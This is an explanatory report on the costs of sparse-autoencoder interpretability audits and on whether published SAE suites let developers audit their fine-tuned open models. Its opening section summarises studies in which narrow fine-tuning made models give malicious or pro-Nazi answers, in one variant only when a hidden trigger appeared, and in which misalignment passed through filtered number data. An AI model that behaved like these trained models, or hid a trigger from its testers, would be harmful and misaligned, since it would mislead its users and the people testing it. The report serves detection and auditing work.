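# The cost of interpretability audits, and whether released tools let developers audit their own fine-tuned open models

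## What an interpretability audit involves

An interpretability audit examines the numbers a language model computes internally as well as the text it produces. Auditors examine these numbers because ordinary testing can miss some behaviours, such as one that appears only when the prompt contains a certain word. The tools for doing this have been expensive to build, but since 2024 Google DeepMind, Alibaba's Qwen team and others have published ready-made ones for some open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

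Suppose a small company sells software to personnel departments. It downloads Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with about nine billion parameters, and trains it further on a few hundred of its own questions and answers about hiring, performance reviews and workplace disputes. The resulting model handles such questions well, but the company wants to know whether the training also changed the model in ways it did not intend.

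Experiments give grounds for the worry. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1, a closed model from OpenAI, on sets of 50 to 200 ordinary-looking examples. One set held 50 workplace questions with answers in the voice of an HR consultant, and models trained on material like this shifted their political lean on subjects the data never touched. After training on 50 pieces of marketing copy for food supplements, with no false claims, the model's score for pushing back against dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point, so a company checking only that its model still worked would have noticed nothing. The political shift also appeared in Gemma-3, an open model from Google. However, the researchers built the slant into these datasets, so the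 experiments cannot show how often a real company's data has one.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. The model then gave misaligned answers, such as malicious advice or praise of Nazi ideology, 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. In one variant the bad answers came only when the prompt contained a trigger, so a tester who did not know the trigger would have seen normal behaviour. The effect was nearly absent in weaker models, but follow-up work they cite found it in chat models as small as half a billion parameters, so a company with a nine-billion-parameter model can't rule it out. Reading through the training data does not fully protect against this either. In *Language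 models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model could become misaligned by training on number sequences that a misaligned model had generated, even after the researchers had filtered out 666, 911 and other numbers with bad associations.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model turns each token, a word or piece of a word, into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then revises that vector layer by layer to predict the next token. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. Qwen3.5-9B-Base has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the document that accompanies Alibaba's interpretability tools. The nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 has 42 layers and activations of 3,584 numbers.

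Each layer has two parts: an attention block, which moves information from one token's position to another's, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe both as reading from a running vector and adding their results back into it, and they call that running vector the residual stream. If a and m stand for what the attention block and the MLP of layer ℓ write, then

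x_ℓ = x_(ℓ−1) + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

The stream after layer 20 is therefore the original token vector plus everything that layers 1 to 20 have added. Later layers receive information from earlier ones only through this stream, so it is a natural place for an auditor to look.

A model's internal activations are easy to record but hard to interpret. In the Qwen model, a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 32,000 residual-stream vectors, or about 131 million numbers, and any one of those numbers may have no meaning on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So if the model represents "this is a legal question", an auditor would look for a direction in the space, which is a pattern across many of the 4,096 numbers in a vector.

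### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller and more specific dataset. The company starts from a base model and ends with a fine-tuned copy. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, the weights being the entries of the matrices by which the layers multiply their vectors. Many developers avoid that expense with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a pair of small matrices beside them. In the notation of *BaLoRA* (2026), a later variant of the method, a layer with original weights θ₀ computes

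y = θ₀x + θ_B θ_A x

Here θ_A reduces the input to r numbers and θ_B expands those back to full size. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million weights, while LoRA with r = 16 trains 131,072, less than one per cent as many. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, LoRA can reduce the number of trained weights by a factor of up to 10,000, according to *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the technique. θ_B usually starts at zero, so the copy starts out identical to the base model and diverges from it during training. After training, the developer can add the product θ_B θ_A to θ₀, and the model then no longer stores the small matrices separately.

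The merged copy has the same layers and vector lengths as the base model, so a tool built for the base model will run on the copy without an error message. Whether the tool's output still means the same thing has to be tested. Training only a small number of weights does not guarantee that the meaning is preserved. Graham and colleagues used LoRA in the Gemma-3 experiment, and the model's views still shifted.

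### Black-box and white-box access

To study activations, an auditor needs the model itself or a service that returns them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability only to send inputs and read outputs. White-box access covers the weights, the activations, the gradients (the quantities that training uses to adjust weights) and the freedom to fine-tune. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as access to the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens.

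Open weights give white-box access to anyone with the hardware to run the model. Alibaba released the Qwen3.5 weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as VentureBeat reported, so the personnel-software company can inspect its model's internals as much as it likes. If it had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, it could query the resulting model but not read its activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) reports that professional evaluators of closed models also often have only black-box access. *Frontier AI Auditing*, from the same month, describes deeper access as highly limited and says developers can refuse it. The company also knows its own fine-tuning data and training settings, which outside auditors usually have to ask for.

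The company still has reason to test outputs. Repeated queries are simple to run, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that their results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Findings from the model's internals are not guaranteed to be. *Gemma 2* (2024), by Google's Gemma Team, advises every user to test rigorously for safety in their own use case before deployment, and that advice applies whatever other tools are available.

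Someone testing a model's outputs can try only so many prompts, and Casper and colleagues note that such queries can show that a failure exists but not that none does. They give the hypothetical example of a model that might pander to a user's politics. An auditor could sample conversations for years without ruling this out. If no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence that the model treats both alike. Casper and colleagues call the methods for reading activations in this way imperfect.

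### The sparse autoencoder

Most of the published tools are sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, the paper behind Google DeepMind's first large release, define it with two equations, an encoder and a decoder:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

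x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The activation x has n numbers. The encoder turns it into f(x), a list of M numbers with M much larger than n, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each position in that list is a latent, and M is the SAE's width. Each latent owns one column of W_dec, which is a direction in activation space. The decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its value and adds them up to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the matrices to make a loss small:

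loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In Gemma Scope, the penalty is the number of active latents, whose average over many tokens is called L0. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, from Goodfire, a startup that builds interpretability tools, uses the sum of the latents' values instead. Without a penalty of this kind, the SAE could spread each activation over thousands of latents, and nobody could interpret the result.

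σ varies between SAE designs. A TopK SAE, the design in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), keeps the k largest latents and zeroes the others, so it needs no penalty. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any value below it, so the number of active latents can differ from token to token. The Qwen SAEs use TopK. Those for the company's base model have 65,536 latents each, of which 50 or 100 may be active at once.

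As a small example, suppose each activation has four numbers, the dictionary has six latents, and the biases are zero. The encoder scores each latent by multiplying the activation by that latent's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results. While the model processes a question about a dismissal, one token has the activation x = (3.1, −1.0, 1.0, −2.9).

| Latent | Direction | Encoder score | After TopK with k = 2 |
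|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (½, ½, ½, ½) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | (½, ½, −½, −½) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (½, −½, ½, −½) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | (½, −½, −½, ½) | 0.1 | 0 |
| 5 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2 times direction 2 plus 4 times direction 3, which equals (3, −1, 1, −3). It differs from x by 0.1 in two entries, so the squared error is 0.02. If someone has established that latent 2 stands for employment law and latent 3 for taking the employee's side, a personnel manager can understand what the four numbers in x represent.

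The same toy example shows how a borrowed SAE can fail. Suppose fine-tuning adds a new component to the activation at this token, making it (4.1, −1.0, 1.0, −1.9). Latents 1 and 4 now score 1.1 each, still too low for the top two. The SAE's output is therefore the same as before, with latent 2 at 2.0 and latent 3 at 4.0, and the new component appears only in the reconstruction error, which rises from 0.02 to 2.42. An auditor who reads only the list of active latents would conclude that nothing had changed. Real dictionaries are vastly larger, and how often this happens in them has to be measured.

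### Building, running and interpreting

The cost of an audit comes from building the tool, running it on the model, and interpreting its output.

The cost of building SAEs made them unaffordable for most people. Each SAE fits one layer of one model, so a full set requires training dozens or hundreds of them. To build their set, Lieberum and colleagues used more than a fifth as much computing power as it took to train GPT-3. Some newer tools, such as attribution graphs and text explainers, also have building costs.

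Running a trained SAE takes comparatively little compute. The auditor feeds prompts to the model, records the activations at some layer and passes them through the SAE's encoder. For the Qwen model, one layer's SAE adds about 268 million multiplications per token to the model's own roughly nine billion, or about 3 per cent. Covering all 32 layers would about double the work. A developer who can serve a nine-billion-parameter model can therefore run the SAEs too, given an engineer who knows how to capture activations. Hosted services remove both requirements but may not last. Goodfire, for example, deprecated its SAE demo and API in February 2026.

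Interpreting latents takes people, or at least judgment, because latents come out of training without labels and there are a great many of them. The Qwen release has two sets of SAEs for the company's base model, one allowing 50 active latents and the other 100. Each set has one SAE for each of the 32 layers and contains about 2.1 million latents. The usual method is to collect passages on which a latent is strongly active and ask a language model what they have in common. Goodfire found that this worked well in many cases but could be unreliable for the most influential latents, because those often fire on punctuation or formatting tokens and the labelling model described the token instead of the information stored there. An auditor with a definite suspicion can instead look for latents that are active in the suspect outputs. The Qwen team did this when a model answering in English slipped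 into Chinese. They ranked latents by activation, found one associated with Chinese text, and subtracted its direction from the residual stream during generation, after which the slip disappeared. The company in the example can't start this way, because it has no known symptom and wants to find out whether there is one.

Justifying a label also takes more work than writing one. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. They consider a label weakly supported if the only evidence for it is selected examples that activate the latent. Support is moderate if the label predicts activity on unseen text, and stronger if it holds up against near misses and counterexamples and distinguishes the latent from similar ones. They add that an inactive latent does not prove the information is absent, since a more specialised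 latent may represent some of it instead.

If a publicly released tool covers the developer's base model, the developer doesn't have to pay to build one, but still has to pay the modest cost of running it and most of the cost of interpreting its output. Any labels released with the tool describe the base model before fine-tuning. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) complain that auditing a new model usually means relearning and reinterpreting its features from scratch. They propose a shared dictionary that researchers would interpret once and then fit to each new model. For every audit, someone would still have to explain and check whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct, and in a fine-tuned model that may be exactly what the developer is looking for.

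The question is whether a developer with no interpretability staff can apply a published tool to a model it has fine-tuned and learn something true about what the training did. Cost reports show how much a release saves, and release documents show whether a tool exists for the developer's base model. Researchers have run base-model tools on fine-tuned copies to see how well they still fit, and have compared models before and after training to find the difference directly. The clearest test is an audit of a planted-behaviour model, which researchers have trained to have a known hidden behaviour, because the auditor's answer is either right or wrong. Validation studies test whether a tool's plausible-looking output is reliable. Developers' current practice is also evidence, because if small developers were already auditing their models this way, there should be some visible sign of it.

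## Reported costs of training sparse autoencoders

Google DeepMind has published the fullest account of what it costs to train a set of SAEs, covering its 2024 Gemma Scope release. The account includes enough detail to calculate the cost of a single SAE and to explain why the full set cost more than a thousand times as much.

### What the builders disclosed

Gemma Scope took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3. In their announcement of the release, Lieberum and colleagues also put it at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute used to run the larger model whose predictions Gemma 2 9B learned to imitate. The two figures agree, given that training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, which makes about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, and a fifth of that is 6.3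 × 10²². Gemma 2 9B has about nine billion weights and trained on eight trillion tokens, which makes about 4.3 × 10²³ operations, and 15% of that is 6.5 × 10²².

The team also saved about 20 pebibytes (PiB) of activations to disk, or about 22,500 terabytes. The team trained each SAE with 16,384 latents on 4 billion tokens, each SAE with about a million latents on 16 billion, and each of the others on 8 billion.

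For its successor, a set of tools for the Gemma 3 models, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters, according to the announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). That is about five times the storage of the first release. The announcement gives no compute figure. Part of the extra computation came from tools that span several layers at once. In a straightforward implementation, the arithmetic these tools need grows with the square of the number of layers, according to the release's technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025).

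Academic groups work with much less compute. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024), mostly from Fudan University, trained 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. Their appendix describes a method for training an SAE for a model of that size on a single A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU introduced in 2020. They give no token count, so readers cannot calculate the total compute for all 256 from the paper.

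*Qwen-Scope* covers the suite most relevant to the personnel-software company but gives the least information about training. Its training section lists the width, layers and sparsity of every SAE and the source of the text, which was the Qwen Team's own pretraining data. It doesn't report the number of tokens, the hardware or the compute used.

### The cost of one SAE

The cost of training an SAE depends mainly on three numbers: the length of the activation (n), the number of latents (M) and the number of training tokens. The encoder multiplies each activation by a matrix with n × M entries, which takes one multiplication and one addition per entry, or 2nM operations. The decoder takes another 2nM. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again as these two steps together, or 8nM. The total is

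operations per token ≈ 12 × n × M

The training estimate for a Gemma 2 9B SAE with 131,072 latents is 12 × 3,584 × 131,072, or about 5.6 billion operations per token, which totals about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations over 8 billion tokens.

Lieberum and colleagues report that eight TPUv3 chips, an older generation of Google's AI processors, handled a batch for an SAE of this width in 45 milliseconds. Each batch held 4,096 activations, so 8 billion tokens make about 1.95 million batches, which take 24.4 hours, or 195 chip-hours. Lieberum and colleagues credit careful optimisation for the chips reaching about half their theoretical speed, so someone else's first attempt would probably take longer.

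The 195 chip-hours cover only the SAE. Training also requires running the language model to produce activations, which takes about two operations per weight per token. For Gemma 2 9B and 8 billion tokens, that is 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, about three times the compute needed to train the SAE. A builder who wants only layer 20, about halfway up, can stop the model there and save about half, but running the model would still take more compute than training the SAE. Google could use the same computation for many SAEs, because one pass through the model yields activations for every layer.

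Storing a model's activations avoids running the model again but takes a lot of space. In Lieberum et al.'s case, each activation holds 3,584 four-byte numbers, so 8 billion tokens take up 115 terabytes for one place in the model, which they round to 100 tebibytes (TiB). According to He et al., a token takes up 2 bytes as text and about 8,000 bytes as an activation of Llama-3.1-8B, even with two-byte numbers.

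Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than generating them again. They add that the exact numbers depend on the infrastructure. For someone who rents everything, generating them again may be cheaper. Suppose storage costs $20 per terabyte per month and an A100 costs $2 per hour. Storing 115 terabytes would then cost $2,300 a month. Running the lower half of Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens would take about 130 A100-hours at half the chip's peak speed, which would cost $260. These prices are round assumptions, not quotes, but they would have to be far off to reverse the result.

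### From one SAE to a full suite

Google trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each of Gemma 2 9B's 42 layers, for a total of 126 sites. An SAE with 131,072 latents takes 195 chip-hours to train, so training one at every site takes about 24,600 chip-hours.

Google then repeated the training at different sparsity levels, because nobody knows in advance how many latents should be active on a token. The release contains over 2,000 SAEs in a little over 400 combinations of model, layer, site and width, or about five sparsity levels for each. At 24,600 chip-hours per level, training at five levels takes 123,000 chip-hours, or 14 years on a single chip. Storage grows more slowly because SAEs of every width and sparsity can be trained on the same saved activations. At 100 TiB each, the 126 places need about 12 PiB. Lieberum and colleagues put the total at about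 17 PiB with the two-billion-parameter model included. The rest of the 20 PiB held extra tokens for the widest SAEs, activations from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and a large reserve of tokens.

Applying the same formula to every SAE in the release, with five sparsity levels throughout, gives about 5.8 × 10²² operations, roughly nine-tenths of what Google reported. The reported total, about a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, can therefore be explained by a moderate amount of compute per SAE multiplied across layers, sites, widths and sparsity levels. The SAEs with a million latents cover just three layers in each of two models but account for about 30% of the estimated total, because each is eight times as wide as the 131,072-latent SAEs and trained on twice as many tokens.

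The same arithmetic gives a rough training cost for the 64 SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen Team released for its base model. If the team used 8 billion tokens per SAE, as Google usually did, training took about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations. On A100s running at half their peak speed and renting for $2 an hour each, that would cost about $6,000. All of Gemma Scope would cost about $220,000 on the same terms. Neither estimate includes storage, failed runs or salaries. The Qwen estimate could be several times too high or too low because the token count is a guess.

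At these amounts, a small company could not afford a full research suite for several models, but it might be able to afford the raw compute to train sparse autoencoders on one model's residual stream. For such a company, the main saving from the release may be the work of getting the training right, rather than the cost of renting compute.

### Single-layer SAEs in recent papers

Several research groups have trained SAEs for one or a few layers and reported what the training required. Jing, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained two SAEs for *Teach the Way It Thinks* and used them to choose and order mathematics problems for training other models. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which tests a theory of SAEs, reports how long a smaller experiment took.

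| SAE | Latents | Reported training time | Cost at $2 per A100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, layer 27 (Jing and colleagues) | 131,072 | 29 hours on 4 A100s (116 A100-hours) | $232 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, layer 27 (Jing and colleagues) | 98,304 | 44 hours on 8 A100s (352 A100-hours) | $704 |
| One language-model SAE (*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*) | not stated | 24 hours on 1 A100 | $48 |

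Training the Gemma 2 9B SAE at layer 20 would take about 80 A100-hours by the formula, plus 130 to run the lower half of the model. This total is within the range Jing and colleagues report for much smaller models, which suggests that their hardware did less useful work per hour.

The two Qwen entries don't fit the formula. Both SAEs were trained on the same 80 gigabytes of web text and Wikipedia. The SAE for the mathematics model has fewer latents and shorter activations, so by the formula it should have cost a little over half as much to train as the other, but it cost three times as much. The most likely reason is a difference in efficiency or settings. The formula is therefore best treated as a lower limit when budgeting for a first SAE, because the actual bill could be several times larger.

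Jing and colleagues trained these SAEs because no public ones existed for Qwen models when they began. They note that Qwen-Scope has since appeared and that later work can build on it. Qwen-Scope covers Qwen3-1.7B, so a group starting now could avoid the 116 hours, but it would still need the 352 hours for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which Qwen-Scope does not cover. Using the trained SAE took much less time than training it. Passing all 103,022 problems in their dataset through it took about one hour on an A800, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market.

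Groups can also train much smaller SAEs. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write by gradually filling in masked text, and trained SAEs on ordinary models for comparison. Each SAE had 16,000 latents and was trained on 150 million tokens. For Qwen-2.5-7B, whose activations are the same length as Gemma 2 9B's, each SAE took less than 1/400 of the arithmetic of Google's 131,072-latent SAE. This made it practical to train 36 SAEs for each model, at six layers and six sparsity levels, and two A800 GPUs were enough for Qwen-2.5-7B. At this scale, nearly all the computation goes into running the language model.

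### The engineering work

The Gemma Scope paper has ten authors and the Llama Scope paper has twelve. Much of the work they describe is moving data, because SAEs are shallow networks that finish each training step quickly and then need more activations.

A batch for Gemma 2 9B holds about 59 megabytes and is used up in 45 milliseconds, so a single training job consumes 1.3 gigabytes per second. Lieberum and colleagues say that reading from disk would have held up training, so they built servers that read each batch once and passed it to many jobs training SAEs with different sparsity levels. When jobs crashed or fell behind, the servers looped through the data again to supply what they had missed.

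He et al. generated activations during training instead of storing them in advance. The language model fills a buffer in memory, the SAE trains on half of it, and the model then refills the buffer. They estimate that saving the activations in advance would have required about 2 terabytes of storage and a disk that reads at least 500 megabytes per second. The drawback is that training SAEs of two widths at the same place in the model requires generating the same activations twice.

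The order in which an SAE receives activations also matters, because activations from the same document resemble one another and would otherwise arrive in long runs of similar examples. Lieberum and colleagues at Google shuffled theirs in groups of about a million. They suspected that a more thorough shuffle would not help much, but did not check. The Llama Scope system reshuffles its buffer each time the buffer refills.

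Training a wide SAE can take more memory than one chip has. An SAE with a million latents for Gemma 2 9B has about 7.5 billion weights, nearly as many as the model itself. Training needs at least 12 bytes per weight for the weight, its gradient and the optimiser state, or about 90 gigabytes in total. The largest A100 has 80 gigabytes, so the builder must split the SAE across several chips, which is called sharding. For small SAEs, it works well to give every chip a full copy and a share of the data. For large ones, the chips would spend too long exchanging gradients, so Google gave each chip a part of the SAE instead.

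Latents that never activate, called dead latents, take up memory and computation but represent nothing. The Qwen Team added a second term to the loss to reduce their number, and reports that almost all the released SAEs ended up with a negligible share. He et al. let every latent be active at first, then lowered the number allowed over the first tenth of training. They found that without this, some latents stayed inactive until about a third of the way through. They considered it acceptable if about 10% of latents stayed inactive over 100,000 tokens and fewer than 2% were active on more than a tenth of those tokens. The Qwen Team also had to discard activations with extremely large values, which made training unstable and appeared most often at the first token of a text in two of the Qwen3 models.

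Finally, the builder has to choose settings. Google tried different values of a parameter that controls how its SAEs learn their thresholds, across several layers and sites, before fixing one for the release. It also rescaled all activations to a standard size so that settings that worked at one layer would work at others. It still had to try a range of values for the sparsity penalty λ every time. Lieberum and colleagues point out that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality, so a builder can't just train many versions and pick the best one by its score. A developer without interpretability staff would struggle most with this step, because recognising a badly trained SAE takes experience, which is harder to get than rented GPUs.

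### Labelling the latents

Labelling latents with a language model adds a cost after training. For each latent, He and colleagues gave GPT-4o the 20 passages on which it was most active. Wang and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-4o mini and added a test in which a language model received the label and predicted which unmarked passages would activate the latent. The test costs extra, but it catches bad labels. One latent was labelled as responding to the lowercase letter "e". The model predicted activity in all 14 test passages, but the latent was active in only four.

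The prompts for each latent include 20 passages for the description and 14 for the test. At 128 tokens each, these passages come to about 4,400 tokens, and instructions bring the total to perhaps 5,000. Labelling all 65,536 latents in one layer's SAE for the company's base model would therefore take about 330 million tokens, and a full set of 32 layers would take about 10.5 billion. If the labelling model costs $1 per million tokens, one layer would cost about $330 and the full set about $10,500, which is more than the estimated cost of the compute for training the set. At ten cents per million tokens, labelling the full set would cost about $1,050.

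Researchers rarely label every latent. He and colleagues had GPT-4o assess 768 of the many millions in their release, and checked some of those by hand. They found about 10% impossible to interpret. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 1,000 latents per SAE. Jing and colleagues used an agent based on GPT-5.4 to describe ten groups of problems and six individual latents, and reviewed the descriptions themselves. A developer could likewise label only the latents that look suspicious. Computing would then cost almost nothing, and the main expense would be the hours of human checking.

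### Cheaper training

Researchers have looked for savings at nearly every step, and the most thorough test concerns storage. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested whether an SAE needs fresh activations throughout training or can repeatedly reuse a smaller set, called a buffer. They trained 96 SAEs on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with four widths, three training lengths and eight buffer sizes. Each comparison kept the total amount of training the same and varied only the number of distinct activations.

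The main measure of quality was explained variance (EV), the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. EV rose quickly with buffer size at first, then levelled off. The table shows the smallest buffer that came within 0.005 of the best EV when the SAEs trained on 1.28 billion activations in total. Storing all 1.28 billion would take 9.54 TiB.

| Latents | Best EV | Different activations needed | Storage needed | Reduction |
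|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20 million | 153 GiB | 64 times |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40 million | 305 GiB | 32 times |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80 million | 610 GiB | 16 times |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160 million | 1.19 TiB | 8 times |

The pattern also held at two other layers, in three Qwen3 models, and with mathematical text and computer code. Koriagin and colleagues describe it with a formula for how many fresh activations a repeated buffer is worth. If U is the number of different activations and R the number of times training repeats them after the first pass, then

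effective activations = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

R* measures how quickly repetition stops helping, and it is 13.7 in the simpler of the two fitted versions. At that value, 20 million activations used 64 times are as useful as about 290 million fresh ones. The other version, which fits better, has a smaller R* for wider SAEs, so they benefit less from repetition.

Little was lost on the measures the researchers used. Results were similar on automatic tests of whether latents had clear descriptions and on tests of whether latents could pick out known concepts. Larger buffers made two of the three widths tested worse on a measure of whether specific latents take over cases that belong to more general ones. However, each setting had only one training run, the longest runs used far fewer tokens than Google's, and the researchers did not measure total running time.

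A small buffer of activations can also miss rare features, such as an unusual topic or a rare trigger, that an auditor may be looking for. Koriagin and colleagues note that, if activations were independent, a feature with probability p of appearing on a token would be missing from a buffer of U activations with probability (1 − p)^U. A buffer of 20 million would miss a feature that appears once in ten million tokens about 14% of the time, and would usually contain only a few examples of it. The full 1.28 billion activations would contain about 128. Losing one such feature would hardly change EV, which is an average over all activations.

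Repeating a buffer can also save compute, because the language model runs over fewer tokens. If the result carries over to Gemma 2 9B and to 8 billion tokens, a buffer one-eighth the size would cut the combined arithmetic of running the model and training its layer 20 SAE by about half. Training the SAE would still take the same amount of compute, so the savings would have been limited for Google, which used almost all its compute to train SAEs.

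Training fewer SAEs reduces that larger cost. *Group-SAE* (2024) proposes training one SAE for several neighbouring layers. The method measures the angles between layers' activations on 10 million tokens, then repeatedly merges the most similar layers until the desired number of groups remains. If 32 layers become eight groups, the builder trains eight SAEs instead of 32. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that the method significantly reduces training time while preserving reconstruction accuracy and interpretability. Google took a simpler approach in its second release, offering two sparsity levels for most layers instead of about five, which gives users less choice.

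A builder can also make each SAE narrower or train it for less time. In experiments by Koriagin et al., the smallest SAE with the shortest training reached an EV of 0.639, compared with 0.720 for the largest with the longest, and needed about an eightieth of the arithmetic for the SAE itself. However, the difference in EV understates what the wider SAE adds. He et al. compared two widths at the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B and found that the wider SAE had a latent specifically for Brexit, while the nearest match in the narrower one responded to historical movements in general. For the personnel-software company, a narrow SAE might have one latent for employment disputes, where a wider one could separate taking the employee's side from taking the employer's.

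Starting from an existing SAE can also reduce training costs. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues took the SAEs for the base models and trained them further on conversations, which made training converge faster. They similarly built their multi-layer tools from latents that single-layer SAEs had already learned. If a released SAE fits a developer's fine-tuned model badly, the developer could in principle train it further in the same way.

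## Released sparse autoencoder suites and the models they cover

A developer can reuse an SAE only if someone has trained one on the developer's base model or a closely related one. Five releases cover three families of open models: Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Google and Alibaba built suites for their own models, and outside groups, mainly Fudan University and Goodfire, built those for Llama.

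### The main suites

Makers usually publish a model in two versions. The pretrained version, often labelled "Base", has only learned to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version is trained further to follow requests. A developer can fine-tune either, so the table lists which version each suite covers. Some suites also contain transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what a layer's MLP computes.

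| Suite | Builder and date | Models | Version | Layers and sites | Latents per SAE | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Google DeepMind, July 2024 | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | Pretrained, plus three layers of the instruction-tuned 9B | All layers of the 2B and 9B, three of the 27B; attention output, MLP output and residual stream | 16,384 to about 1 million | CC BY 4.0 |
| Llama Scope | Fudan University and partners, October 2024 | Llama-3.1-8B | Pretrained | All 32 layers; the same three sites, plus transcoders | 32,768 and 131,072 | Not given in the paper |
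| Goodfire's Llama SAEs | Goodfire, from December 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B | Instruction-tuned | Residual stream at one layer of each model (layer 50 in the 70B) | Not given in the announcement | Not given in the announcement |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | Both | All layers; the same three sites, plus transcoders and some tools that span several layers | 16,384 to about 1 million | CC BY 4.0 |
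| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba's Qwen Team, May 2026 | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B | Pretrained, except the instruction-tuned Qwen3.5-27B | All layers; residual stream only | 32,768 to 131,072 | Qwen's own |

Llama Scope has 256 SAEs, covering 32 layers, four sites and two widths. The 64 at one of those sites are, strictly speaking, transcoders. The 14 groups in Qwen-Scope add up to 544 SAEs, two for every layer of seven models. The models with "A3B" in their names are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token. For these, *Qwen-Scope* includes a narrow set of SAEs with 32,768 latents each and a wide set with 131,072 each.

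Gemma Scope 2 is the only suite that covers both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of every model. To train the instruction-tuned SAEs, Google DeepMind took user prompts from two public collections of chats and had the Gemma models write the replies. The personnel-software company was fortunate to start from Qwen3.5-9B-Base, because the SAEs for the 9B model cover only the pretrained version. At 27B, they cover only the instruction-tuned version.

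The suites also differ in their training text. The Qwen Team sampled its own pretraining data, and Google used text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's pretraining data. These choices probably suit the SAEs to the models, but outsiders can't check which subjects are rare in either collection. Zhengfu He and colleagues trained Llama Scope on SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code, which anyone can search.

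Google's suites are under CC BY 4.0, which allows commercial use with credit. The models Alibaba's suite covers are under Apache 2.0, but the *Qwen-Scope* model card for Qwen3-30B-A3B specifies a separate Qwen licence for the SAEs. A company should read that licence before using the SAEs commercially.

### Delays and missing models

Early suites came out soon after the models they covered. Gemma Scope came out about a month after Gemma 2 9B, and Llama Scope three months after Llama 3.1. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) announced API access to Goodfire's SAEs on 23 December 2024, 17 days after Meta released the model. Goodfire has since closed the API, but it had published the weights, so the SAEs are still available.

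Model makers have since taken longer to release suites for their own models. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and Gemma Scope 2 nine months later, in December. Alibaba took about a year to release SAEs for the Qwen3 models. It took at least two months for Qwen3.5-9B, which was already out when an independent developer published an SAE for it in March 2026.

After a delay of that length, the maker may have released a newer model. Google has released Gemma 4 in four sizes, but in August 2026 its developer documentation still listed suites only for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Google may never release one for Gemma 4. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team wrote that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" but still hoped the release would be useful.

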